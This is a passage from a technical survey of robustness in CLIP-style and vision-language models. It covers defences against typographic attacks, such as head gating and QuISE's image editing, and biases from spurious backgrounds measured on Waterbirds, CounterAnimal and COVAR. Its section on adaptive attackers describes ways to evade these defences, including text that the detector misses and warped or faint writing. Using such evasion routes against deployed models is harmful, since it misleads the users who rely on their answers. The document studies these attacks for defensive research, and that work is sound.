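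The gate's advantage looks smaller once robustness is matched. The gated nTAS version is about as robust as Dyslexify, slightly better on RTA-100 and slightly worse on PAINT, and its accuracy on plain images is 0.2 points higher, or about ten images in 5,000. Under attack, the gate is 0.5 to 5.6 points less accurate than switching the same heads off permanently. Its clearest benefit is for bigG, where switching off the heads chosen using the clarity score lowered accuracy on plain images by 3.3 points and the gate reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

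The choice of heads matters, at least in CLIP. Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads for each model, equal in size to the sets chosen by the clarity score. Switching these off changed accuracy under attack by −5.1 to +7.9 points on average and lowered accuracy on plain images by 3.9 to 11.6 points.

### Telling a chat model to ignore text, or editing it out

Protecting only the class token does little for most chat models, because they use the patch features. The simplest alternative is to add an instruction to the prompt. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) found that adding "unaffected by typographic texts" helped LLaVA-1.5, but a warning Westerhoff and colleagues tried made almost no difference. A more elaborate version, artifact-aware prompting, has the model inspect the image for suspicious text or logos before it answers.

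Lu and colleagues change the image instead. They had found that an attack word loses most of its power when its meaning no longer bears on the question. Their defence, QuISE, uses this in five steps:

1. The chat model lists the text it can read in the image, and a separate text detector locates it.
2. The chat model selects the pieces of text that could affect its answer to the question.
3. QuISE proposes replacement words, and the chat model accepts those that have nothing to do with the question or the image.
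4. An editing program writes two different replacements over the selected text, which gives two edited images.
5. The chat model answers the question for both. If the two answers are valid and agree, QuISE reports them. Otherwise it reports the model's answer to the original image.

This works for models that are available only through an interface, since it needs neither weights nor training. To measure it, the team recorded for each image whether the answer was correct without the attack ($c=1$), under attack ($a=1$), and under attack with the defence ($d=1$). They then computed

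$$\text{recovery}=\frac{|\{c=1,\,a=0,\,d=1\}|}{|\{c=1,\,a=0\}|},\qquad \text{harm}=\frac{|\{a=1,\,d=0\}|}{|\{a=1\}|}.$$

Recovery is the percentage of attack-caused errors that the defence corrects. Harm is the percentage of correct answers under attack that the defence makes wrong. The table gives both, along with accuracy over 8,558 attacked images.

| Model | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, artifact-aware prompting | Accuracy, QuISE | Recovery, QuISE | Harm, QuISE |
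|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 52.0 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8 | 46.2 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 45.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 71.9 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |

More than half of these images come from the self-generated attacks, the hardest of the three sets. On that set, QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 17.1% to 63.7% and InternVL3.5's from 4.5% to 39.2%, but both models still got many questions wrong.

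The harm rate counts only attacked images, so it understates how much the defence hurts performance. Lu and colleagues also tested QuISE on 1,000 questions about unaltered images whose answers depend on reading text, such as the name on a sign. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5% of its usual score. Comparing two edits is meant to prevent this loss. If the answer depends on the text, different replacements should produce different answers, and QuISE then falls back on the original. The loss probably arises when the model, without the original text, makes the same wrong guess for both edits.

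With a single edited image and no comparison, the model kept only 40.5% of its reading score. Requiring three edits to agree raised this to 83.2% but slightly lowered recovery. Deleting the selected text instead of replacing it raised accuracy under attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points but retained 37 to 42 points less of the reading score. QuISE spoiled none of about 9,000 answers to questions about aircraft, food and everyday objects that required no reading. It also needs more computation, since each protected answer takes several calls to the chat model as well as text detection and image editing.

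### When a model should read

Hufe and colleagues recommend their "dyslexic" models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading. That rule is reasonable for a skin lesion classifier but doesn't help with a chat model, which may have to ignore the text on a sticky note to answer one question and read it out to answer the next.

In 2025, Waseda and colleagues introduced RIO-Bench in *Read or Ignore?* to test whether chat models can tell when to read the text in an image and when to ignore it. The published results for head-based defences cover only cases where the text should be ignored. Liu and colleagues switched off text-reading heads in the image encoders of seven chat models and asked questions for which the text in the image was a distraction. Averaged over three levels of difficulty, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 44.4% to 46.1%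 for Gemma 3 4B, and it did not change for InternVL3.5-14B. Liu and colleagues call the gains substantial in their abstract, but the largest average gain was 1.7 points.

Part of this gain may not come from removing text-reading heads. When Liu and colleagues switched off random heads in the same layers of Gemma 3, accuracy on the easy and medium questions was about the same as when they switched off the selected heads. Switching off the selected heads did better only on the hard questions, with 28 more correct answers out of 3,166, and the team does not claim that its heads are better than random ones in chat models. They leave the loss of reading ability to future work, so it is unknown whether the model loses more on questions that require reading text than the small amount it gains on questions that require ignoring it.

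Another approach is to let the task determine what the encoder represents. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image. On ImageNet photographs with the name of another class written on them, the encoder could embed either the object or the word, depending on the instruction. With a misleading sticker in the middle of the image, telling the encoder to ignore the text raised accuracy above the 48.3% baseline. The encoder can still read text, but whoever writes the instruction has to know in advance whether the text matters.

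### Attackers who know the defence

Security researchers usually test a defence against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this but call such a test infeasible for typographic attacks, because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise a choice of words. An attacker can still adapt without gradients by trying many words, fonts and positions and keeping whatever works, much as Goh and colleagues found some of their strings in 2021. Anyone can run such a search against the defended models, since Hufe and colleagues have released them.

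Liu and colleagues are more cautious and describe their method as a static defence against a static family of attacks. The heads it selects respond more to the look of writing than to its meaning. Ranking heads with scrambled letters gave a similar order to ranking them with real words (a rank correlation of 0.98 for the Base model and 0.79 for the Huge one), so new wording or another ordinary font should not get around the defence. Strongly warped or very faint text might, and so might text that reaches the class token through heads the method didn't select. The gate could add another weakness, because a head stays switched on if the text keeps its output just below the threshold.

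If QuISE fails to locate the text, it returns the model's original answer, so an attacker only needs writing that the chat model can read and the text detector misses. The chat model also selects the text that QuISE replaces, and writing that misleads its answer might mislead this selection too. Lu and colleagues do not report testing either possibility, so the recovery rates of 68 to 75% apply to attacks designed without QuISE in mind.

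## Backgrounds and correlated attributes in zero-shot classification

Backgrounds and correlated attributes can also influence a model's prediction more than the object in the image does. They are harder to remove than a written word because they are part of almost every photograph. Much of the evidence on how strongly they affect CLIP comes from Waterbirds and CelebA, two benchmarks that researchers first used to test supervised classifiers.

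### Two benchmarks for trained classifiers

Waterbirds, a dataset by Sagawa and colleagues, consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images, which include 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 on land.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair colours, and the spurious attribute is gender. The correlation occurs naturally in the photographs. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, so a classifier that never labels a man as blond loses very little training accuracy.

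Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested eleven pretrained models on nine benchmarks of this kind. They also compared three ways of classifying with the same frozen embeddings from CLIP's ResNet-50: zero-shot classification, a linear probe, and an adapter, which is a small network that transforms the image embedding before CLIP compares it with the class descriptions. They trained the probe and the adapter on the benchmark's labelled training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy and, after the slash, average accuracy, both in percent.

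| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6 / 92.2 | 7.9 / 93.5 | 60.8 / 96.0 |
| CelebA | 74.0 / 81.9 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 36.1 / 94.2 |
| Living-17 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 70.7 / 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1 / 69.9 | 51.3 / 77.7 | 68.8 / 86.0 |

The CelebA row shows the difference between a trained gap and a zero-shot gap most clearly. Training a linear probe raised average accuracy by 13 points and lowered worst-group accuracy by 62 points. Both classifiers used the same image encoder, so the probe must have learned the shortcut from CelebA's training labels. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on those labels, and its gap is only 7.9 points.

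### Where a zero-shot gap comes from

On Waterbirds, however, zero-shot CLIP has a gap of 55.6 points even though it was not trained on the benchmark's 95% correlation. At least three things could explain this gap. The web data may link waterbirds with water, in the way Ye and colleagues describe for captions that leave out the background. The wording of the class descriptions may favour some groups over others. Some groups may also be harder to recognise than others, whatever the background.

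The Living-17 row shows that a large gap can occur without a spurious cue. Its groups are subtypes of the same class, such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape", and they are almost equally common in the training data. Zero-shot accuracy in the worst group is still only 6.0%. (The introduction to Zhang and Ré's paper gives this figure for CelebA, but their table lists it under Living-17.) A linear probe does much better because the balanced labels teach it which animals the class includes.

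Accuracy for all four Waterbirds groups makes it possible to separate the effect of the background from the difference between the two kinds of bird. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues report these figures for OpenAI's CLIP, for a CLIP model they trained themselves, and for a modified version called CLIPpy:

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
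|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 88.3 | 70.1 | 99.1 | 90.5 |
| Their own CLIP | 80.2 | 48.1 | 71.7 | 38.8 |
| CLIPpy | 76.9 | 74.9 | 84.1 | 80.0 |

For OpenAI's model, the wrong background lowers accuracy by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds, an average of 13.4. Averaged over both backgrounds, accuracy is 79.2% for waterbirds and 94.8% for landbirds, a difference of 15.6 points. The 13.4-point background effect and the 15.6-point class difference add up to the 29-point gap between the best group and the worst, so more than half of the gap comes from the difference between classes. It is unclear from these figures whether waterbirds are harder to recognise or the class descriptions favour landbirds.

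By contrast, the model that Ranasinghe and colleagues trained themselves scores about 32 points lower when either kind of bird appears on the wrong background, far more than the 9-point difference between the classes. Two CLIP models can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on the background, even on the same images.

Ranasinghe and colleagues attribute the problem to how poorly CLIP locates objects. When they compared each image position with the class names, CLIP tended to assign the main object's label to every position, including the background. CLIPpy takes the maximum of each feature across patches instead of using a class token, and it starts from weights pretrained on images and on sentences. The wrong background lowers its accuracy by only 2.0 points for waterbirds and 4.1 for landbirds. Since pooling and starting weights both changed, the result doesn't show which mattered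 more.

### How far the prompt moves the numbers

The same model can look robust or fragile on Waterbirds depending on the class descriptions. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) measured worst-group accuracy with plain class names and with the background added, as in "waterbird with water background". *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) had CLIP choose among the names of individual bird species, then reported whether the chosen species was a landbird or a waterbird. The ResNet-50 figure for class names comes from Zhang and Ré.

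| Model | Class names | Class names with background | Species names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 36.6 | – | 72.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 | 43.5 | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 | 10.4 | 83.6 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 | 5.8 | – |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 | 29.4 | – |

Worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 ranges from 10.4% to 83.6% depending on the description, a much wider range than the one between models in any column. Naming the background helped the smaller CLIP model and hurt the other three, including ALIGN by 44.5 points. A published worst-group figure for Waterbirds therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model, and figures from different papers are comparable only if the prompts match.

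A toy example from Adila and colleagues helps to explain why. Suppose embeddings have one direction that runs from land to water and another that runs from landbird to waterbird. A landbird photographed over water might have the embedding

$$\mathbf{x}=0.7\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{water}}+0.3\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{landbird}},$$

and the class descriptions might be

$$\mathbf{c}_{\text{waterbird}}=0.4\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{water}}+0.6\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{waterbird}},\qquad \mathbf{c}_{\text{landbird}}=0.4\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{land}}+0.6\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{landbird}},$$

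where $\mathbf{z}_{\text{land}}=-\mathbf{z}_{\text{water}}$ and $\mathbf{z}_{\text{landbird}}=-\mathbf{z}_{\text{waterbird}}$. The score for "waterbird" is then $0.7\times0.4-0.3\times0.6=0.1$, and the score for "landbird" is −0.1, so the model gives the wrong answer.

The mistake occurs only if the background is present in both the image's embedding and the class description's. If the background makes up a share $b$ of the description and the bird makes up the rest, the score for "waterbird" is $0.7b-0.3(1-b)=b-0.3$, so the same photograph gets the right label when $b$ is below 0.3. Species names probably have a smaller background share than "waterbird", which contains the word "water". They also describe the bird more precisely, which would help even if the background share stayed the same.

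Prompts matter less for CelebA. With plain class names, the four models that Adila and colleagues tested had worst-group accuracies of 72.7 to 79.7% and gaps of only 2.6 to 7.4 points. Adding gender to the descriptions changed worst-group accuracy by −9.8 to +2.2 points. Several methods aim to remove the background's influence, including one by Adila and colleagues that uses text embeddings and needs no training.

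### CounterAnimal

Images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds are artificial, and a benchmark that is hard for classifiers trained on labels may miss the shortcuts CLIP learned from the web. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, since researchers had mostly chosen earlier test sets with ImageNet models in mind. Their alternative, CounterAnimal, contains real photographs of 45 kinds of animal that are also ImageNet classes. According to *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the dataset, the photographs come from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife, and the team removed low-quality and ambiguous ones by hand.

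The common group of photographs shows animals against their usual backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, while the counter group shows them against plausible but less usual ones, such as polar bears on dirt. The drop in accuracy from the common group to the counter group is meant to measure how much a model relies on the background.

CLIP models consistently do worse on the counter group. In the original paper, all of them had gaps of more than 5 points, whatever their size or training data. When Rubinstein and colleagues repeated the measurement, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost 15.0 points. AlphaCLIP is a variant that accepts a mask along with the image. With a mask covering the whole picture, it fell from 79.0% to 62.0%.

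Wang and colleagues found that larger models and better training data reduce the drop. Consistent with this, Rubinstein and colleagues measured a gap of about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, a web dataset selected by a trained filter. Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that CLIP's objective cannot by itself provide additional robustness.

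The most surprising result in *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* is that models trained on ImageNet labels lost less accuracy than CLIP. The paper's project page describes the ImageNet models as more robust, while the published abstract more cautiously states that the spurious features in CounterAnimal have limited influence on them. If either claim holds for backgrounds in general, training on web captions gave CLIP a shortcut that training on labels did not.

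### Did CLIP's own errors shape the split?

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that CounterAnimal divides its photographs into easy and hard sets by CLIP's accuracy. This split makes CLIP look worse than other models even if all of them rely on backgrounds equally.

To see why, suppose a model's accuracy on animals against background $b$ is $d_b+e_b$, where $d_b$ reflects how easy those photographs are for any model and $e_b$ is the particular model's own strength or weakness there. If someone picks the backgrounds on which CLIP does well and those on which it does badly, the gaps are roughly

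$$\text{gap}_{\text{CLIP}}=\Delta d+\Delta e_{\text{CLIP}},\qquad \text{gap}_{\text{ImageNet}}=\Delta d+\Delta e_{\text{ImageNet}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the chosen backgrounds. The selection makes $\Delta e_{\text{CLIP}}$ positive. It does nothing of the kind for $\Delta e_{\text{ImageNet}}$, which will be near zero if the two models have unrelated weaknesses. Someone who selected the backgrounds by an ImageNet model's accuracy would get the reverse result. Wang and colleagues had criticised earlier test sets for a bias of exactly this sort in CLIP's favour.

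The drop also occurs in CLIP models with other architectures and training data, so the selection alone doesn't explain it. The dataset must contain something difficult for web-trained models in general. But the selection does weaken the claim that ImageNet models are less sensitive to backgrounds than CLIP.

Tests based on other cues rank models differently. *From What to How* (2025) searches CLIP's internal components for ones that contribute unexpectedly strongly to confident ImageNet predictions, and reports more than 220 failure cases found this way. It then measures how well models separate true members of a class from misleading images, including ones based on 50 dataset-specific artifacts known from earlier work. CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but handled ambiguous class names and text in images much worse. The test may favour CLIP because the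 50 artifacts are specific to a dataset that CLIP was not trained to classify.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) also bears on the difficulty term $\Delta d$. For 89 models, the study compares accuracy on the images of each class that show its spurious cues most strongly with accuracy on those that show them least. The per-class gaps had a strong average correlation of 0.69 between models, so which classes have large gaps depends a good deal on the images and not only on the model. The study also found that CLIP became considerably less robust, relative to its accuracy, after the researchers trained a linear head on ImageNet labels on top of its frozen image encoder. This resembles the CelebA result, in which labels introduced a shortcut that zero-shot CLIP barely showed.

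### Removing the background

If the background causes the drop on CounterAnimal, the drop should disappear when the background does. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with a procedure called OCCAM:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions, ideally one for each object.
2. For each region, the procedure replaces everything else with grey, crops the image around the region and enlarges it.
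3. CLIP classifies each of these edited images.
4. The procedure selects one region as the main object and reports CLIP's answer for it.

They selected the region in two ways. One was to choose the region that gives the true class the highest probability, which requires knowing the answer. The other was to choose the region on which an ensemble of five CLIP models is most certain. The table shows the results for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The first four rows show worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and UrbanCars and overall accuracy for the other two, all in percent. The last row shows the difference between common and counter accuracy in percentage points.

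| Benchmark | Original image | Region chosen by certainty | Region chosen with true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |
| CounterAnimal gap | 15.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

UrbanCars adds a second cue to each car, such as a fire hydrant for city cars or a cow for country cars. ImageNet-D consists of generated images, such as plates in a swimming pool. Isolating the object removes almost all errors on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, but more than half of the gap remains on CounterAnimal.

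The gap stayed above 5 points for every CLIP model in the original CounterAnimal paper. It hardly changed for the DataComp and DFN-5B models, so the background seems to explain very little of their gap. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the counter photographs may be about 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than the background.

Choosing the region with the true label could favour pieces of background that suggest the right class, but this happened in only five of 100 sampled Waterbirds images, and hand-checked masks gave almost the same accuracy (96.7% against 96.0%). On CounterAnimal, the two ways of choosing the region give nearly equal gaps. A bigger problem is that the procedure also enlarges the animal and places it on plain grey, neither of which is being tested. The 6.5-point drop in the gap for ViT-L/14 is therefore not purely an effect of the background.

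### Which part of the image drives the decision

Masking shows what happens when the background is gone, whereas Agarwal and colleagues try to measure which parts of the original image a prediction rests on. Their method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), groups the image patches into clusters with similar embeddings, so that the water, the bird and the sky might each form a cluster. It then blocks attention to one cluster at a time in every layer and recomputes the similarity between the image and the class description. The importance of cluster $k$ is its share of the total loss in similarity:

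$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_{j}(s-s_j)},$$

where $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity without cluster $k$. Suppose that blocking the bird lowers the similarity from 0.27 to 0.21, and that blocking the water lowers it to 0.25. With only these two clusters, the bird has an importance of 0.75 and the water 0.25.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with noise, a few at a time, and tracking CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. The faster accuracy falls, the better the scores identify what the model uses. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.18 for CCI and 0.25 for the best earlier method.

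They then used CCI to sort CLIP's errors. A segmentation model separated the object from the background, and they counted an error as background-driven if the important regions for the predicted class were mainly in the background. For the remaining errors, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the predicted and true classes looked alike, such as chimpanzee and siamang.

CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy images and 46.6% of its hard ones. Backgrounds drove only 6.2% of the errors on the easy set and 7.3% of those on the hard set. That is about 2.0% and 3.4% of all images, so background-driven errors account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the sets. Confusions between similar species made up 60.4% of the errors. Some differences between the sets are unrelated to background, such as the poses of the flamingos.

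This estimate is much lower than the one from masking, where the gap for ViT-L/14 shrank by 6.5 points out of 15. The models differ, but the definitions probably matter more. A jaguar that CLIP labels a cheetah counts as a confusion between similar species if CLIP's evidence lies mostly on the animal, even if the background decided between two nearly equal scores. CCI's error count also ignores correct answers that depend on the background. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP recognising a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water. Such a prediction would fail on unusual backgrounds, perhaps because CLIP would confuse the ouzel with a similar bird. The attribution figure is therefore closer to a lower bound on the influence of the background, and the masking figure may be too high because it includes the effect of enlarging the animal.

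### Newer models on controlled backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a benchmark that places the same object in different surroundings. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track or a kitchen. They then made 11 variants of each edited image by changing the size, viewpoint or orientation, for 396,000 images in total.

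Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. The loss ranged from almost nothing for a few classes to more than 50 points for others, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular class. Some of the loss may come from the editing, which could alter the object or leave visible traces.

The table compares ten models on the images with changed backgrounds. The third column shows background-driven errors as a percentage of all images, calculated by multiplying the error rate by the background-driven share. The last column is the background-driven share of errors after the object was also resized.

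| Model and training data | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, all images | Share of errors after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 33.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 30.1 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 | 32.7 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 30.2 |
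| ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN-5B | 65.2 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 30.4 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 at 256 pixels | 57.5 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 33.6 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 at 384 pixels | 64.1 | 19.8 | 7.1 | 36.8 |
| SigLIP 2 SO/14 at 224 pixels | 63.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 42.3 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 at 256 pixels | 54.8 | 36.0 | 16.3 | 45.7 |

SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, is more accurate than OpenAI's models, except for its version with 32-pixel patches. However, its ViT-B/16 makes background-driven errors about as often, on 7.1% of images, compared with 7.0% for the first SigLIP and 7.5% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The larger SO version makes them on 9.3%. Resizing the object roughly doubles the share of images with background-driven errors for most models, probably because a smaller object gives the model less information.

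Agarwal and colleagues draw two further conclusions that their figures only partly support. The first is that curated training data reduces reliance on the background. Among the ViT-L/14 models at the same resolution, however, the background-driven share ranges only from 15.7% for DataComp to 17.1% for OpenAI's data. The second is that smaller patches consistently reduce this share. They do in the DataComp models (14.2% with 16-pixel patches, 23.6% with 32-pixel patches) and in SigLIP 2, but OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has a lower share than its ViT-B/16 (14.0% against 15.6%) and a higher one only after resizing (38.2% against 33.9%).

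## Finding and removing spurious directions with text prompts

CLIP places images and sentences in one embedding space, so a sentence such as "a photo of a water background" can describe a cue that the model should ignore. The sentence's embedding serves as an estimate of the spurious direction, along which image embeddings vary with the background. Subtracting an embedding's component along this direction requires no labelled images or training. Because the subtraction is simple, the performance of these methods depends mostly on how well the sentences' embeddings estimate the direction.

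### Projecting out a direction

Let $\mathbf{v}$ be a vector of length 1 along the spurious direction and $\mathbf{x}$ an embedding. The part of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{v}$ is the multiple $t\mathbf{v}$ that comes closest to $\mathbf{x}$. Minimising

$$\|\mathbf{x}-t\mathbf{v}\|^2=\|\mathbf{x}\|^2-2t\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+t^2$$

gives $t=\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$. Subtracting this part leaves

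$$\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{x})=(I-\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top})\,\mathbf{x}=P\mathbf{x}.$$

The matrix $P$ maps $\mathbf{v}$ to zero and leaves every vector at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$ unchanged. Because $P$ is symmetric and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, $(P\mathbf{x})^{\top}(P\mathbf{c})=\mathbf{x}^{\top}P\mathbf{c}$, so projecting the image embedding, the class embedding or both gives the same score.

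Suppose embeddings have only two axes, one for the bird (positive for a waterbird) and one for the background (positive for water). Let the class vector be $\mathbf{c}=(0.8,\,0.6)$, where a positive score $\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{c}$ means "waterbird". The 0.6 is the shortcut, because it lets water count as evidence for a waterbird. A waterbird on land at $(0.5,\,-0.9)$ scores

$$0.8\times0.5-0.6\times0.9=-0.14,$$

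which is wrong. With $\mathbf{v}=(0,\,1)$, the projection turns the image into $(0.5,\,0)$, which scores 0.40 and gets the right label.

Suppose the estimate is $\mathbf{v}=(-0.5,\,0.866)$, which is 30 degrees off the true background axis. The image has a length of 1.030, and its component along this $\mathbf{v}$ is −1.029, so the projection removes almost all of it. The remainder, about $(-0.015,\,-0.009)$, scores −0.02, so the image is still misclassified. The table shows the scores for all four groups.

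| Image | Original score | Background axis removed | Badly estimated axis removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (0.5, 0.9) | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Waterbird on land (0.5, −0.9) | −0.14 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Landbird on land (−0.5, −0.9) | −0.94 | −0.40 | −0.88 |
| Landbird on water (−0.5, 0.9) | 0.14 | −0.40 | 0.02 |

An estimate off by less than 29 degrees on the same side would have corrected both errors. Even the exact projection reduces the scores of birds on their usual backgrounds from ±0.94 to ±0.40. If a bird that is hard to recognise got the right label only because of its background, it will now get the wrong one. Worst-group accuracy can therefore rise while average accuracy falls.

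### Estimating the direction from several sentences

One sentence gives a noisy estimate. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, collect the embeddings of several spurious prompts as the columns of a matrix $A$ and remove everything those columns span:

$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}.$$

For a single column of length 1, this is the projection derived above. They apply it only to the class embeddings, so the images need no processing. Editing text embeddings also suits image generators, because they take a text prompt as input.

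A handful of prompts may not describe an attribute fully. To improve the estimate, the team adds pairs of prompts that should mean the same once the attribute is gone, for instance "a photo of a landbird on land" and "a photo of a landbird on water". The differences between the two embeddings in each pair form the columns of a matrix $Z$. The calibrated projection stays close to $P_0$ while making these differences small:

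$$P=P_0\,(I+\lambda ZZ^{\top})^{-1}.$$

The second factor multiplies a vector's component along each singular direction of the pair differences by $1/(1+\lambda\sigma^2)$, where the singular value $\sigma$ measures how much the differences vary along that direction. If $\lambda\sigma^2$ is 9, a tenth of the component remains. The component along any direction in which the pairs agree does not change. The calibration therefore also shrinks parts of the background that the spurious prompts missed, as long as the pairs differ in them.

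The formula needs no training, and Chuang and colleagues report that it reduces both social bias and spurious correlations, but a person still has to write the prompts. In *Target Bias Is All You Need*, Jang and colleagues instead have a language model write sentences about the bias. They use these sentences and a general set of unlabelled images to learn to split each image embedding into a biased part and a neutral part. Their method needs no task-specific prompts, but someone must still say which bias to remove.

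### RoboShot

The method by Adila and colleagues, RoboShot, also leaves the choice of cues to a language model. It edits the image embedding in five steps:

1. Ask a language model for the spurious differences between the classes. For waterbirds and landbirds, it might answer "water background" and "land background".
2. Embed both phrases with CLIP's text encoder, subtract one embedding from the other and scale the result to length 1. This is a harmful direction.
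3. Ask for the true visual differences, such as "long beak" and "short beak", and compute helpful directions in the same way.
4. Project each harmful direction out of the image embedding.
5. Add to the embedding its own component along each helpful direction, which doubles that component.

The directions do not have to be exact. The landbird over water from the previous section has embedding $0.7\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{water}}+0.3\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{landbird}}$. If the harmful direction is slightly contaminated, at $0.9\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{water}}+0.1\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{landbird}}$, projecting it out leaves $-0.024\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{water}}+0.220\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{landbird}}$, which CLIP classifies correctly. Amplifying an equally imperfect helpful direction then raises the landbird part to 0.434. In simulations, the method worked well as long as the noise in the directions was no more than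 10 to 20% of the signal.

The results on real images vary more. The table gives average accuracy and, after the slash, worst-group accuracy, both in percent.

| Model | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, RoboShot | CelebA, before | CelebA, RoboShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.7 / 27.9 | 82.0 / 54.4 | 80.1 / 72.7 | 84.8 / 80.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.7 / 27.3 | 79.9 / 45.2 | 80.6 / 74.3 | 85.5 / 82.6 |
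| ALIGN | 72.0 / 50.3 | 50.9 / 41.0 | 81.8 / 77.2 | 86.3 / 83.4 |
| AltCLIP | 90.1 / 35.8 | 78.5 / 54.8 | 82.3 / 79.7 | 86.0 / 77.2 |

On Waterbirds, the method raises worst-group accuracy by 18 to 27 points for three of the four models. The abstract calls the loss in overall accuracy trivial, which is true on average over the paper's nine datasets but not on Waterbirds, where ViT-L/14 loses 8.8 points and AltCLIP loses 11.6. ALIGN, the fourth model, loses 21.1 points of overall accuracy and 9.3 points of worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, AltCLIP's worst-group accuracy also falls by 2.5 points.

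The removal step is what hurts ALIGN. Strengthening the helpful directions alone raised its worst-group accuracy to 56.4%, while removing the harmful ones alone lowered it to 41.6%. Adila and colleagues plotted the two kinds of direction and found them hard to tell apart in ALIGN's text space. Projecting out the background therefore also removes much of the bird, as in the badly estimated example.

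The choice of language model also matters. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% with ChatGPT's suggestions but only 32.4 to 39.9% with those of three weaker models, still above the 27.9% for plain CLIP. On other datasets, weaker models' suggestions sometimes reduced worst-group accuracy. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, suggestions from GPT-2 and LLaMA lowered it from 82.1% to 74.0% and 71.9%, respectively.

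A single phrase may also carry several concepts, since land, for example, usually appears with sky or cattle. Adila and colleagues therefore asked a language model for many concepts related to each cue and averaged their embeddings, hoping the unrelated parts would cancel. In a separate Waterbirds experiment, worst-group accuracy was 29.6% without RoboShot, 31.5% with the original directions and 55.1% with the averaged ones. As expected from a better estimate of the background, average accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.8% with the averaged directions.

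### Attention heads with text labels

Text can also locate the parts of the encoder that supply the cue. Because CLIP's final class token is a sum, the text-based decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues writes the image embedding as

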